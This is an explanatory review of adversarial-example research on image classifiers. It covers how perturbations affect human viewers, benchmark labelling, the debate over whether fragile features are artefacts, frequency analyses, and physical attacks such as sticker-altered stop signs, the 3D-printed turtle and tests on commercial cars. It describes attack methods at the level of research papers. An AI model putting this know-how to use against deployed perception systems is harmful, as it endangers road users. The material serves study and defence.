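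None of these choices was a mistake, because an omelette is neither a cat nor a truck. Participants made relatively few errors when shown a single altered picture and asked what it was, even with perturbations of 16/255. So Goodfellow was wrong that these perturbations don't affect people at all, but nearly right that they don't cause people to make the same mistakes as networks. Veerabadran and colleagues agree that the effect on people is "not nearly as dramatic" as the effect on networks.

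The type of network used to make the perturbations also affected people's choices. The researchers made some with a convolutional network, which analyses small neighbouring areas of a picture, and others with a self-attention network, which can compare distant parts directly. When people had to choose which of the two versions looked more like the target class, they clearly favoured the self-attention network's. That network's perturbations followed the edges of objects more closely, and it relied somewhat more on shape when classifying.

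### Perturbations from robust networks

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found a much larger effect when they made perturbations with adversarially trained networks. They showed 119 people each picture for 200 milliseconds and had them choose among nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab. Perturbations made with an ordinary network barely changed the answers, but perturbations of the same size made with an adversarially trained network led people to choose a different category from the original about 90% of the time. When the perturbations targeted a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

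These perturbations had an L2 length of 30, which is equivalent to changing each of a picture's 150,528 values by about 20/255. That is two and a half times the greatest length that an L∞ bound of 8/255 would allow. Gaziv and colleagues call this small because people can still recognise a picture after random noise of the same length is added, and because two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. Blending in part of a real photograph from the target category, up to the same length, had no effect. The perturbations were therefore very efficient, but they were much larger than the invisible change to the panda.

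The result fits Ilyas and colleagues' account of features. Adversarially trained networks rely mainly on robust features, so an attacker has to alter those features, and people evidently use many of them too.

Gaziv and colleagues explicitly don't claim that people owe their own robustness to something like adversarial training, and they suggest that more biologically plausible mechanisms might give a similar match. They also don't claim that robust networks find every perturbation that would change what people see. The match is imperfect, since people typically needed a perturbation about twice as large as a comparable robust network did for the same disruption.

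Whether these people made a mistake depends on how we define the right answer. Petersen and Zech define an input's true class as the one a person would assign, so if nearly everyone who looks at an altered picture of a dog reports something else, its true class has changed and it isn't an adversarial example. Gaziv and colleagues instead judge answers by the category of the original photograph, so they count the new answers as errors. Elsayed and colleagues had noticed that if human judgement defines the right answer, there can be no adversarial examples for people. They largely avoided the problem by comparing hurried viewers with unhurried ones.

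### When the benchmark's label is out of date

The same question affects how researchers measure networks. To learn how far adversarial training could go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of computer-generated pictures and fitted curves to the results. The curves helped them train a network with a robust accuracy of 73.71% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, about three percentage points above the previous record. Of the 2,629 pictures this network got wrong under attack, 727 no longer clearly showed the original class. The curves level off near 90%, and reaching that level with existing methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024.

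They estimate that people would also score about 90% on the attacked pictures, and they take the two figures as evidence of a common limit. Some of the agreement could be luck, because they assume that people would correctly label all 7,371 pictures that the network got right, and they extend the curves to perhaps a billion times the computing power of the largest training run. But the human study shows that the attack changed what people saw. Its three participants were 25% less accurate on the attacked pictures than on the originals, so poor picture quality alone can't explain their errors.

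Removing the 727 pictures from the test raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%, but the new score may be too high. The attack needs only one perturbation that works. If that one obscures the horse, another might fool the network and leave the horse visible, and removing the picture ignores that possibility.

Still, people don't share most of the network's failures. By the study's rule, people kept the original label for 1,902 of the 2,629 pictures. The network gets 632 test pictures wrong even without an attack, and these don't count as adversarial examples. Even if all 632 are among the 1,902, that leaves 1,270 pictures, or about 13% of the test set, that fool the network without changing class for people.

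The record has hardly moved since. In April 2026, Bartoldson and colleagues' network was still first on the RobustBench leaderboard. A version with an extra processing step called MeanSparse scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, which made it the most robust of the 98 CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel compared at 8/255. But an attack adapted to MeanSparse reduced its robust accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's. The 98 models average 53.44% under AutoAttack.

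Attacks that change an image's true class matter most near the top of this ranking. An attack on an ordinary network rarely changes what people see, so the network's near-zero robust accuracy fairly describes its vulnerability. Attacks on the most robust networks change what people see more often, and the benchmark then marks a network wrong for giving the answer that people would give. It also marks a network correct for still answering "horse" when the horse is no longer recognisable.

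*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes a similar problem and an error in other researchers' attack code. In 2024, Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan had proposed a defence that combines predictions from many layers of a network. Jie Zhang, Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini and another colleague then reported an attack that reduced its robust accuracy to almost zero. Their code ran PGD up to twenty times in a row. It kept each run's changes within 8/255 of the previous run's output instead of the original picture, so the total change could reach 160/255. Fort measured about 16/255 after two runs and 31/255 after four. Zhang and Tramèr acknowledged the mistake in December 2024.

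With the bound enforced, Fort measured a robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. This shows that Zhang and colleagues' published attack had not established what they claimed, but not that the defence is strong. Fort tested a more powerful version of the defence than they attacked, and describes the figure as preliminary. The 38 CIFAR-100 models in Bunzel's comparison average 32%, although under a different attack.

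Fort also found that some properly bounded attacks changed what people saw. At a lecture in November 2024, he showed the audience an altered picture of a house that the network labelled "road" and one of the sea that it labelled "mountain". Given a short list of classes, the audience agreed with the network both times. Two selected pictures can't show how often this happens, but Bartoldson and colleagues' larger study suggests that it isn't rare for robust networks.

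### Models that describe pictures

Some recent attacks on vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, rely on other models to judge success. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), which attacked four open models, used a separate language model to compare their descriptions before and after the attack. This can show that a description changed, but not whether people would also have described the altered picture differently. The risk that people would be affected too is probably low for very faint perturbations, such as those of at most 4/255 in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026), since people made few errors at four times that size in Veerabadran and colleagues' study.

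Bartoldson and colleagues' labelling study allows a rough comparison between people and GPT-4, which is now an old model. GPT-4 gave the original label to 44% of the pictures their network got wrong, while the three people averaged about 64%. The attack wasn't aimed at GPT-4, so the gap doesn't show how either would perform under a direct attack.

*Search-Based Testing of Modality Sensitivity in Vision Language Models* (2026) has a better design for comparing people with current models. Its participants saw the same perturbed picture and prompt as the model and drew boxes around the objects requested in the prompt. They could also reject the task if the picture or prompt was unclear, which the forced-choice experiments did not allow. If people reject a picture as unreadable, a model's failure on it is weak evidence of a difference between the model and people.

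## Adversarial examples as artefacts

Networks pick up patterns in photographs that people can't see. Some of these patterns help to classify new photographs, but that doesn't mean a classifier should use them. The philosopher Cameron Buckner made this point in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, November 2020). He thought that researchers arguing over whether the patterns were signal or noise had overlooked a third possibility, that they were artefacts.

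### Patterns that come from the equipment

Buckner takes the relabelling experiment to show that at least some of the patterns aren't noise, because they helped a new network classify ordinary pictures. Defenders of the networks concluded that the patterns belong to the data but that people can't see them. Buckner objects that a pattern can support reliable predictions and still be an artefact, which he defines as a systematic, reproducible pattern that arises when instruments interact with the world.

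A train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes. The drop is regular and informative, but a listener who had never heard of the Doppler effect might think the driver had changed the note. Weather forecasters, who understand the effect, use it to estimate how fast something is approaching. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020), an earlier and longer version of the argument, adds another example. Flickering sunlight in a forest in Germany reliably gave Buckner a migraine aura, a jagged shape that spreads across the field of vision. The aura was not part of the forest, but while he lived in Germany it was a perfect sign that he was cycling through that forest on a sunny day.

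The example closest to machine learning is the Gibbs phenomenon. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves. If the signal jumps from 0 to 1, the sum overshoots to about 1.09 just after the jump. Adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump but doesn't get rid of it. The overshoot marks where the jump is, so it can help someone time heartbeats from an electrical recording, but someone using it to calibrate a pacemaker would get the voltage wrong by about 9%.

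Early image-generating networks left faint checkerboard patterns in their pictures. Researchers traced these to how far a filter moves at each step, and redesigned the filtering operation to remove them. Buckner wants a similar explanation of the patterns behind adversarial examples, so that people know when to use them, correct for them or discard them.

His argument shows that a third possibility exists, but not that any known adversarial example falls under it. He calls it possible, "perhaps even likely", that networks produce useful artefacts, but he doesn't trace any adversarial pattern to one. He also warns against dismissing a pattern just because people can't see it. Many animals have four kinds of colour-detecting cell, while most people have three, so a bird's plumage can look dull to us but striking to another bird, which detects real contrast that we miss.

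### Green and grue

Buckner connects this to what the philosopher Nelson Goodman called the new riddle of induction. Every emerald examined so far has been green, so we expect the next one to be green too. Goodman invented a rival word, "grue", which means green before a certain date, say the start of 2050, and blue after it. Every emerald examined so far has therefore been grue as well as green. By the same reasoning, we should expect emeralds to stay grue, and so to turn blue in 2050. Nobody believes this, but it is hard to say what is wrong with the reasoning, because the evidence for the two predictions is identical.

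Goodman argued that "grue" seems contrived, with a date built into it, only because we start with "green" and "blue". If "bleen" means blue before 2050 and green after it, a person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue before 2050 and bleen after it, and would think "green" was the contrived word. Goodman concluded that we prefer "green" only out of established habit. W. V. Quine replied that the habit isn't arbitrary, because evolution shaped us to notice the similarities that helped our ancestors survive.

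Evolution didn't prepare us to notice the patterns behind adversarial examples, but Quine never showed that such patterns are unfit for science. He expected mature sciences to stop relying on our everyday sense of similarity. Buckner's example is AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. When it first entered an international competition, in 2018, it beat the best conventional models on 40 of 43 test proteins. Buckner speculates that networks succeed at this task by using patterns spread across the whole protein that people can't grasp. If so, science would lose a lot by refusing to use them, although explanations based on them might never give anyone a feeling of understanding.

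The fragile twin feature for Nakkiran's black and white squares is almost exactly like grue. Engineers can't distinguish the twin from the sum of pixel values it copies by testing more images from the same source, just as nobody can distinguish green from grue by examining more emeralds before 2050. But engineers are better placed than Goodman was, because they can attack a picture today to create conditions in which the two features differ, whereas he couldn't bring 2050 forward.

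Simplicity is an unreliable guide to artefacts, even if it helps with Goodman's riddle. A popular answer to the riddle is that scientists should prefer simpler hypotheses, and Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's new riddle of induction*, proposes a solution that relies partly on the complexity of a model's assumptions. But Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, describe a modified version of MNIST in which the position of a single pixel reveals the digit. A rule that reads the pixel is much simpler than one that recognises handwriting, and it fails on images without the pixel.

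### Detail too fine to see

Any picture can be split into waves of light and dark. Low-frequency waves change slowly and carry broad shapes and areas of colour, while high-frequency waves change from one pixel to the next and carry fine texture. Hendrycks and Gilmer, in their *Distill* comment on superficial patterns, pointed to models that learn from high frequencies alone. Engstrom and colleagues welcomed the finding as support for their view that models use whatever is useful, even if it looks meaningless to people.

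Yin, Gilmer and colleagues filtered ImageNet photographs so severely that people could see almost nothing in them, then trained and tested a network on the filtered versions. The network was more than 50% accurate. Guessing among the 1,000 classes would score 0.1%, and an ordinary network scored 76% on unfiltered photographs. With the opposite filter, which reduced the photographs to blobs of colour, accuracy was still above 30%.

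This shows that fine detail contains information about the class, but not that an ordinary network relies on it. To test whether it does, researchers have to train a network on pictures with the detail and then remove the detail from the pictures it classifies. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) reports that a standard CIFAR-10 network was only 18.6% accurate on heavily blurred pictures, while a network trained with a penalty that favours low frequencies was 78.3% accurate on the same pictures. The coarse information was therefore enough to classify most of them, but the standard network had not learned to classify them from that information alone.

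Fine detail on its own is a poor basis for recognising ordinary pictures. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained networks on one part of the frequency range and tested them on unfiltered CIFAR-10 pictures. Networks trained on low frequencies scored between 62% and 77%, depending on the cut-off. Those trained on high frequencies scored between 9% and 20%, where guessing would have scored 10%. Yin and colleagues' network did much better because its test pictures had the same filter as its training pictures. The networks in the relabelling experiment did recognise ordinary pictures, so the fact that networks can use high frequencies is not enough to explain their success.

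Many researchers assumed that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency noise, and several proposed JPEG compression as a defence because it discards fine detail. These defences failed. Yin and colleagues found that an ordinary network is sensitive to changes at all but the lowest frequencies, so an attacker who can't use high frequencies can use others. Wang and colleagues smoothed the filters in a network's first layer to make it respond less to fine detail. This raised accuracy under PGD only from 0.3% to 8.6%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 85.6% to 63.1%. Adversarial training gave 40.3% accuracy under the same attack.

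The frequencies that matter also differ between datasets. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) found that attacks on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks concentrate on high frequencies, while attacks on ImageNet networks concentrate on low and middle ones. Deleting 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies from the training images lowered accuracy by about 2% on CIFAR-10 and 35% on ImageNet. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) concludes that both the dataset and the model's own bias towards certain frequencies matter.

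The term "high-frequency" describes a pattern's scale but not its origin. Fine detail in a photograph of a cat can come from the fur, the camera's sensor or file compression. *What Can Style Transfer and Paintings Do For Model Robustness?* (2020) reports that classifiers became more robust to noise after training on photographs that a network had redrawn in the style of a painting. Much of this benefit disappeared when the researchers filtered out high-frequency signals that nobody could see, so the visible brush strokes could not explain all of it. The same filter made far less difference with real paintings, which suggests that the helpful signals probably came from the redrawing software. These signals are a good example of an artefact in Buckner's sense because they were useful, reproducible and a product of the processing.

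### Other things called artefacts

Researchers also use "artefact" for quirks in how a dataset was collected or labelled. One example is the added pixel that indicates the digit in the modified MNIST. The pixel is really in the picture, not a distortion from an instrument, but it correlates with the digit only because the people who built the dataset put it there. Researchers can test for this kind of artefact by collecting pictures in another way and checking whether the pattern still predicts the label.

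An artefact can also be a fault in an attack or a measurement. Under an L∞ bound, PGD's sign step turns a smooth wave into a square one, which contains high frequencies that the smooth one doesn't. Maiya and colleagues point out that even an attack restricted to low frequencies therefore adds high ones. A researcher who used such attacks to find out which frequencies a network is sensitive to would partly be measuring the attack. Maiya and colleagues saw the same differences between datasets when they used L2 attacks, which don't have the sign step, so this fault can't explain their main result. Correcting it requires a change to the attack, not to the network or its data.

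The three senses of "artefact" are easy to mix up because one observation can fit them all. For example, perturbations that make a classifier label dogs as cats might contain speckle. The speckle could come from the network's design, from a camera that took most of the cat pictures, or from the attack's sign step. It could also match the texture of cat fur, in which case it isn't an artefact.

### Looking for a usable test

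Buckner proposes starting with a classification of fragile features and the conditions that produce them. He builds on two kinds that Goh constructed. He would discard one of these, contaminated features, because their useful part works better alone. He compares contaminated features to grue.

Goh's other kind is an "ensemble" of many weak features. If each of 100 independent features points to the correct class 54% of the time, their sum is correct about 84% of the time. But an attacker who can shift every feature toward the wrong class by a fifth of its usual spread reduces that to 16%. Buckner describes ensembles as robust and suggests that science might keep them, whereas Goh describes them as non-robust. The difference matters because ensembles can explain adversarial examples only if they are non-robust.

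Buckner next proposes triangulation, a method from sociology in which researchers ask the same question in several independent ways and trust an answer that recurs. Existing results show that the conclusion depends heavily on which ways are chosen. Adversarial examples often transfer between architectures, which suggests that the patterns aren't artefacts of one design. But Li and colleagues found that they transfer poorly between networks given different kinds of training, which suggests that some are artefacts of learning from labels. Buckner acknowledges that it is hard to know what to vary. Triangulation is also limited because networks trained on the same files will all learn any patterns that the camera or file format introduced.

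High accuracy on new test pictures doesn't show whether a network has learned a feature of the objects or an artefact of how the pictures were taken. Error Statistics' *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) discusses an argument by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues that matching human accuracy is weak evidence that networks recognise objects as people do. They appeal to severe testing, the idea that a claim is supported only when it passes a test it would probably have failed if it were false. If the same camera took the training and test pictures, the claim that a pattern belongs to cats would pass an ordinary accuracy test even if the pattern came from the camera.

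The preprint includes another test, which Buckner left out of the published version. Under this test, a pattern is more than an artefact if people can change the world by acting on it. Treating his migraine aura would have changed nothing in the forest, so the aura fails. A pattern that a network had found in proteins would pass if scientists could produce a chosen protein shape by altering it. The test is sensible for proteins but poor for photographs, since editing a photograph never changes the animal, whether the edit affects the ears or an invisible speckle.

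A better test for photographs is to keep the object the same and change the equipment. It gives the right answer in Buckner's own examples. A passenger on the train hears the horn at a constant pitch, and another cyclist can ride through the forest without seeing an aura, but an instrument that measures light would still detect the contrast in the bird's plumage. For image classifiers, researchers could photograph the same animals with several cameras, save the images in several file formats, and check whether a fragile pattern still predicts the class. Mouton and colleagues recommended a similar approach for medical images.

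Passing this test wouldn't make a pattern safe to use. A faint speckle could be a real property of cats' fur, appear in every photograph from every camera, and still be easy for an attacker to reverse. Buckner is mainly asking which patterns scientists should trust when nobody is tampering with the data, whereas a security engineer has to account for tampering.

### Are the networks wrong at all?

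Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, goes further and suggests that networks may classify adversarial examples correctly. He thinks critics often compare machines with an inflated idea of human performance, a bias he calls "anthropofabulation". He argues that if the patterns networks use are valid, and people miss them because human senses are less acute, using them shouldn't count against a network's intelligence. He says that rejecting these patterns because people don't use them would be a "flat-footed form of anthropocentrism".

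He is right that invisibility to people is a bad reason to reject a pattern. But a valid pattern doesn't make the network's classification of an altered picture correct. A thermometer that reliably measures the temperature of a room will still get it wrong when someone holds a match under it. Similarly, a network may have learned a pattern that really does indicate gibbons, and still be wrong about a photograph of a panda to which someone has added that pattern. He says in his preprint that there is usually no fact about what an adversarial example really depicts, because someone made it artificially. But an altered photograph of a panda still depicts a panda, because a panda was in front of the camera.

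Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, worries that a network may succeed by finding a real feature of the data that researchers can't see, leaving them with good predictions they don't understand. This is the reverse of the case of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from the people around him. A theory of artefacts wouldn't solve Boge's problem, because researchers can establish that a pattern isn't an artefact and still not know what it is.

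## Stickers on road signs and the security of deployed systems

Security engineers have to assume that someone may tamper with a model's input. In the best-known example, from 2017, a classifier labelled a stop sign with a few black and white stickers on it "Speed Limit 45". This result does not by itself show that anyone with a printer can make self-driving cars ignore stop signs. Yet *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) infers "a huge risk" for automated driving directly from the fact that imperceptible changes can fool networks.

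That conclusion requires much more than a classifier's error. The perturbation has to work when seen through a camera and keep working as the car approaches. It has to fool software that finds the sign in a street scene, using a vision model the attacker has probably never seen. The car then has to act on the mistake, and someone has to prefer this method to easier ones.

### Printed photographs

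Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, tested whether perturbations survive printing. They attacked Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, and printed the altered pictures next to the originals on an office printer. They photographed the pages with a phone and used codes in the corners to crop each picture exactly. Each test used 102 randomly chosen pictures, with perturbations limited to an L∞ bound of 16/255.

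| Attack | Accuracy on altered files | Accuracy on photographs of altered pictures | Accuracy on photographs of originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (one step) | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% |
| Several steps | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% |
| Several steps towards the least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% |

Printing and photographing the pictures hardly weakened FGSM, but the attack that worked best on the digital images became the least effective. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that attacks with many steps rely on finer adjustments, which are lost in the photograph. They did not try to make the perturbations survive this process, so an attacker who did could probably do more damage. But they also took the photographs in ordinary indoor light with the phone roughly straight above the page, and those conditions are much easier for an attacker than the conditions on a road.

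*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) followed the same design with a newer phone, but printing destroyed the perturbations from ordinary attacks (FGSM and PGD), and the network classified the photographs correctly. Perturbations designed to allow for the printing often survived and in many cases reduced accuracy to zero. The equipment may explain why FGSM did so much worse than in 2016.

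### Changing the distance

In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that a car is protected from altered signs because its camera captures each sign from many distances. They printed altered stop signs on A4 paper, photographed them from half a metre and from a metre and a half, and ran YOLO on the photographs. YOLO is a detector, which finds objects in a scene and labels them, whereas a classifier only labels the picture it receives.

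| Printed sign | Detected from 0.5 m | Detected from 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered (100 signs) | 65% | 28% |
| Altered to fool the detector, several steps | 29% | 27% |
| Unaltered (another 30 signs) | 67% | 30% |
| Altered to fool a sign classifier, FGSM | 47% | 7% |

The perturbations made for the detector more than halved its success rate up close but had almost no effect from further away. Those made for the classifier were coarser and were more effective from further away. Lu and colleagues conclude that a perturbation works best at a particular distance, so a car that takes a majority vote over many video frames should still recognise the sign. They also attached altered posters to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. The detector labelled one poster a sports ball in two frames and labelled it correctly in all the others.

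Their title is far stronger than their argument. In the text, they say that "current constructions" fail when seen from a moving car, and ask whether someone could make a perturbation that works from most views. They also admit that their attack needlessly targeted parts of the detector's output unrelated to stop signs. The failure of a few attacks that weren't designed for a moving camera is weak evidence that attacks designed for one would fail too.

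Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, designed one the same month. An ordinary attack searches for a picture that fools the network as it stands. Theirs searches for one that does so on average over many random changes of view:

maximise over x′ the average over t of [ log P(target | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

Here x is the original, x′ the altered version and t a random change, such as a rotation, a different distance or dimmer light. P is the probability the network assigns to the attacker's chosen wrong class, d measures the visible difference, and λ sets the weight of that difference. For solid objects, t includes rendering the object from a random viewpoint, so the attack can compute how to paint its whole surface.

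Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle painted this way and photographed it from 100 viewpoints. Inception v3 classified it as a rifle in 82 photographs, as another wrong class in 16 and as a turtle in 2. A baseball designed to be classified as "espresso" was less effective, with 59 photographs classified as espresso and 10 classified correctly. Fooling the classifier across a wider range of views generally required a more visible perturbation.

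Lu and colleagues had asked whether a perturbation could survive large changes of view, and the turtle shows that it can. Athalye and colleagues also claim to have shown "conclusively" that adversarial examples are a practical concern in real-world systems. However, they attacked a public classifier whose weights they had and did not test any real-world system.

### What the stickers fooled

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, made their stop sign in a similar way. They optimised the perturbation's average effect over real photographs of a stop sign, taken from different distances and angles, and over artificially altered images. They confined the perturbation to patches that look like graffiti, which drivers are used to ignoring, and favoured colours that a printer can reproduce. The patches are easy to see, but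 a person still reads the sign as "STOP".

The network classified the sign as "Speed Limit 45" from all 15 positions tested, which were between 5 and 40 feet away. It did the same in 84.8% of the frames sampled from video taken in a car moving at up to 20 miles per hour. Stickers that spelled out words produced that classification from only 10 of the 15 positions, and the five positions where they failed were all within ten feet of the sign.

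Eykholt and colleagues attacked a small network that they had built themselves and whose weights they had full access to. It has three convolutional layers, sorts pictures into 17 kinds of American road sign, and was 91% accurate on ordinary test pictures. It can't find a sign in a street, so the researchers cut the sign out of every frame by hand. They say in the paper that attacking detectors is outside its scope. With rougher, partly random cropping, the network gave the intended wrong answer about 70% of the time and some wrong answer about 90% of the time.

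*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, October 2017) tested two public detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on Eykholt and colleagues' videos. Both detected the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. A detector has to draw its own box around the sign, and the box is imprecise, so the sticker pattern is shifted and rescaled when the sign is classified. Lu and colleagues also point out that nobody needs a classifier for neatly cropped road signs except as part of a detector.

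This time they added, "We do not claim that detectors are necessarily immune to physical adversarial examples." They claimed only that nobody had yet shown one that worked. Two months later, three of the four researchers showed one themselves. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) optimised a pattern over videos of a camera approaching stop signs. It fooled Faster R-CNN and transferred to YOLO. They printed three such patterns and stuck them on a real sign. Two fooled Faster R-CNN only occasionally, and a third, much more extreme pattern worked better. They suspect that, in the drive they illustrate, the sign's low contrast with a tree behind it may have helped.

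After this, the October paper needed no correction because its title and text claimed only what was known at the time, but the July paper's title was out of date within five months.

### Four cars on a rooftop

An attack that fools a public detector on a researcher's computer may still fail against a car. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four recent car models from popular brands in the United States. They rebuilt three published attacks, including Eykholt and colleagues', and made a version of each against each of two public detectors, hoping it would also fool the cars. The attacks were meant to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limits, which made 30 combinations of attack, detector,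 car and sign. The researchers drove past each altered sign three times, at 5 miles per hour on a rooftop car park, and counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

Two of the 30 combinations succeeded every time, both against the stop-sign function of the same car, and the rest failed every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer in the original papers. Part of that gap comes from how success was counted, because earlier researchers generally averaged over video frames, whereas Wang and colleagues scored each whole drive. But the attack with the highest original rate, 89.8%, failed on all four cars.

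Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory is a major reason. They showed a car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed that place. An attack can hide a sign from such a car only if it works at every moment when the car could detect the sign.

Suppose a car has ten independent chances to detect the sign and the attack defeats each with 90% probability. The sign stays hidden through all ten only 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the time. At 50% per chance, it stays hidden about 0.1% of the time. Memory helps the attacker when the goal is to make the car detect a sign that isn't there, because a 10% chance of success at each of ten moments gives a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Real video frames aren't independent, so the effect would usually be smaller,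 but it can still be large. When Wang and colleagues rescored earlier hiding attacks to account for memory, the reported success rates of some fell from about 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the model.

However, memory can't explain the whole pattern in the cars, because the car that was fooled had memory and the one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign function. Some of the perturbations may not have transferred to the cars' detectors, which would have made memory irrelevant. Wang and colleagues call memory only "one potential major factor", and their results support that wording.

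Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is generous because it includes all the sales of five brands, and they tested one model from each of four. By contrast, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports consistently fooling one commercial car in real driving conditions. So an outsider could fool the sign recognition in some commercial cars, but the published attacks don't work on cars in general. Wang and colleagues measured what the car displayed to its driver, so their results don't show whether any car would have driven through a junction.

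### Knocking the sign over

Even an attack that worked on every car would matter little if attackers had no reason to use it. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, observe that someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or put a bag over it. Both methods work on every model, in any light and from any angle, and require no knowledge of machine learning. Stop signs also blow down in the wind, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

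This is part of a broader criticism of research on defences. Gilmer and colleagues describe a standard game in well over fifty papers, in which the attacker receives a random input and may change it only within a small bound. They then looked for real attackers who have to play by those rules, and sorted the cases by what the attacker is free to do:

| What the attacker must do | Example |
|---|---|
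| Keep the change undetectable | None found |
| Preserve particular content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Avoid looking suspicious | Wearing a disguise past a face-recognition camera and a guard |
| Deliver some content of a given kind | Sending spam or malware |
| Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone |

People watching a pirated boxing match don't mind a strange border around the picture. Spammers write their messages from scratch. In several of these cases, a subtle change would help the attacker, for example by delaying discovery, but an attacker who can't make a subtle change can still make an obvious one.

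Gilmer and colleagues also show that a defence against small changes can give little protection against larger ones. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network had withstood many attacks within its bound of 0.3 per pixel. When Gilmer and colleagues changed only the background, without limiting the size of the change, the network's accuracy fell to 0%. An attacker could also fool the network by drawing a random line across the image, which took a median of six tries and no access to the weights.

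The simplest attack is to submit ordinary, unmodified inputs until the model gets one wrong. Many defences make this easier by lowering accuracy on such inputs.

Ian Goodfellow, one of the five authors, disagrees with part of this in the paper. He argues that the total number of errors matters less to security than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against other models. FGSM finds errors in a single predictable step. Goodfellow would choose between models by estimating how often attacks will occur. In one comparison reproduced in the paper, a defended model was better than an undefended one only if attacks of the assumed kind occurred at least 7.1% of the time.

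Both points can be true, because a predictable error is a greater security risk than a rare, accidental one only if someone has a reason to exploit it. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios are only sketches, so the empty row in their table shows only that they found no example in 2018. The comparison with a knocked-over sign is also imperfect, because people notice a fallen sign and put it back, whereas stickers could stay up for months.

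### Testing without an attacker

Researchers can also study small perturbations for reasons unrelated to crime. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) gives the example of testing a self-driving car against worst-case inputs even if nobody believes an attacker would try to crash it. Carlini and colleagues, who again include Goodfellow, list such testing as a separate motive from security, along with measuring the gap between machines and people. They argue that if a determined adversary can't make a system fail, unforeseen random events are unlikely to make it fail.

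A network that resists every perturbation within a bound will also resist any accidental change within it, but one that fails against a computed perturbation may almost never fail by accident, because rain and camera noise don't follow its gradient. Such a failure is evidence about how the network works, as the disputes over linearity and features show, but it is a poor estimate of how often a car will misread a sign in bad weather.

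Gilmer and colleagues largely accept this defence of the research. They had excluded work with other motives from their criticism, and they suggest presenting defences against small perturbations as contributions to machine learning rather than to security. They add that Goodfellow and his co-authors intended the small-perturbation problem as a toy problem in 2014 and hoped its solution would carry over to other problems, but that the best solutions had not done so by 2018.

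Carlini and colleagues want every evaluation to state a threat model, whatever its motive and even when nobody expects an attack, because otherwise no experiment could prove a claim of robustness wrong. The motive does affect which test is right. A spam filter facing outsiders may need testing only against people who can't see its weights, whereas a worst-case test of a car's vision system should give the tester full access to it.

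### When an attack fails

The opposite mistake is to treat a failed attack as proof of safety. In the best-known case, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reports getting around seven of nine defences proposed in papers for ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Many attacks use a model's gradient to find inputs that cause errors. These defences made the gradient useless for that search, so such attacks could fail even though the errors remained.

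Gilmer and colleagues describe a warning sign in some published papers, which reported better robustness against an attacker with full access to the model than against one without it. That can't be right, because the better-informed attacker could always ignore the extra information. The stronger attack's search probably got stuck. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) counts more than 50 defences from leading venues that researchers later bypassed with attacks adapted to them.

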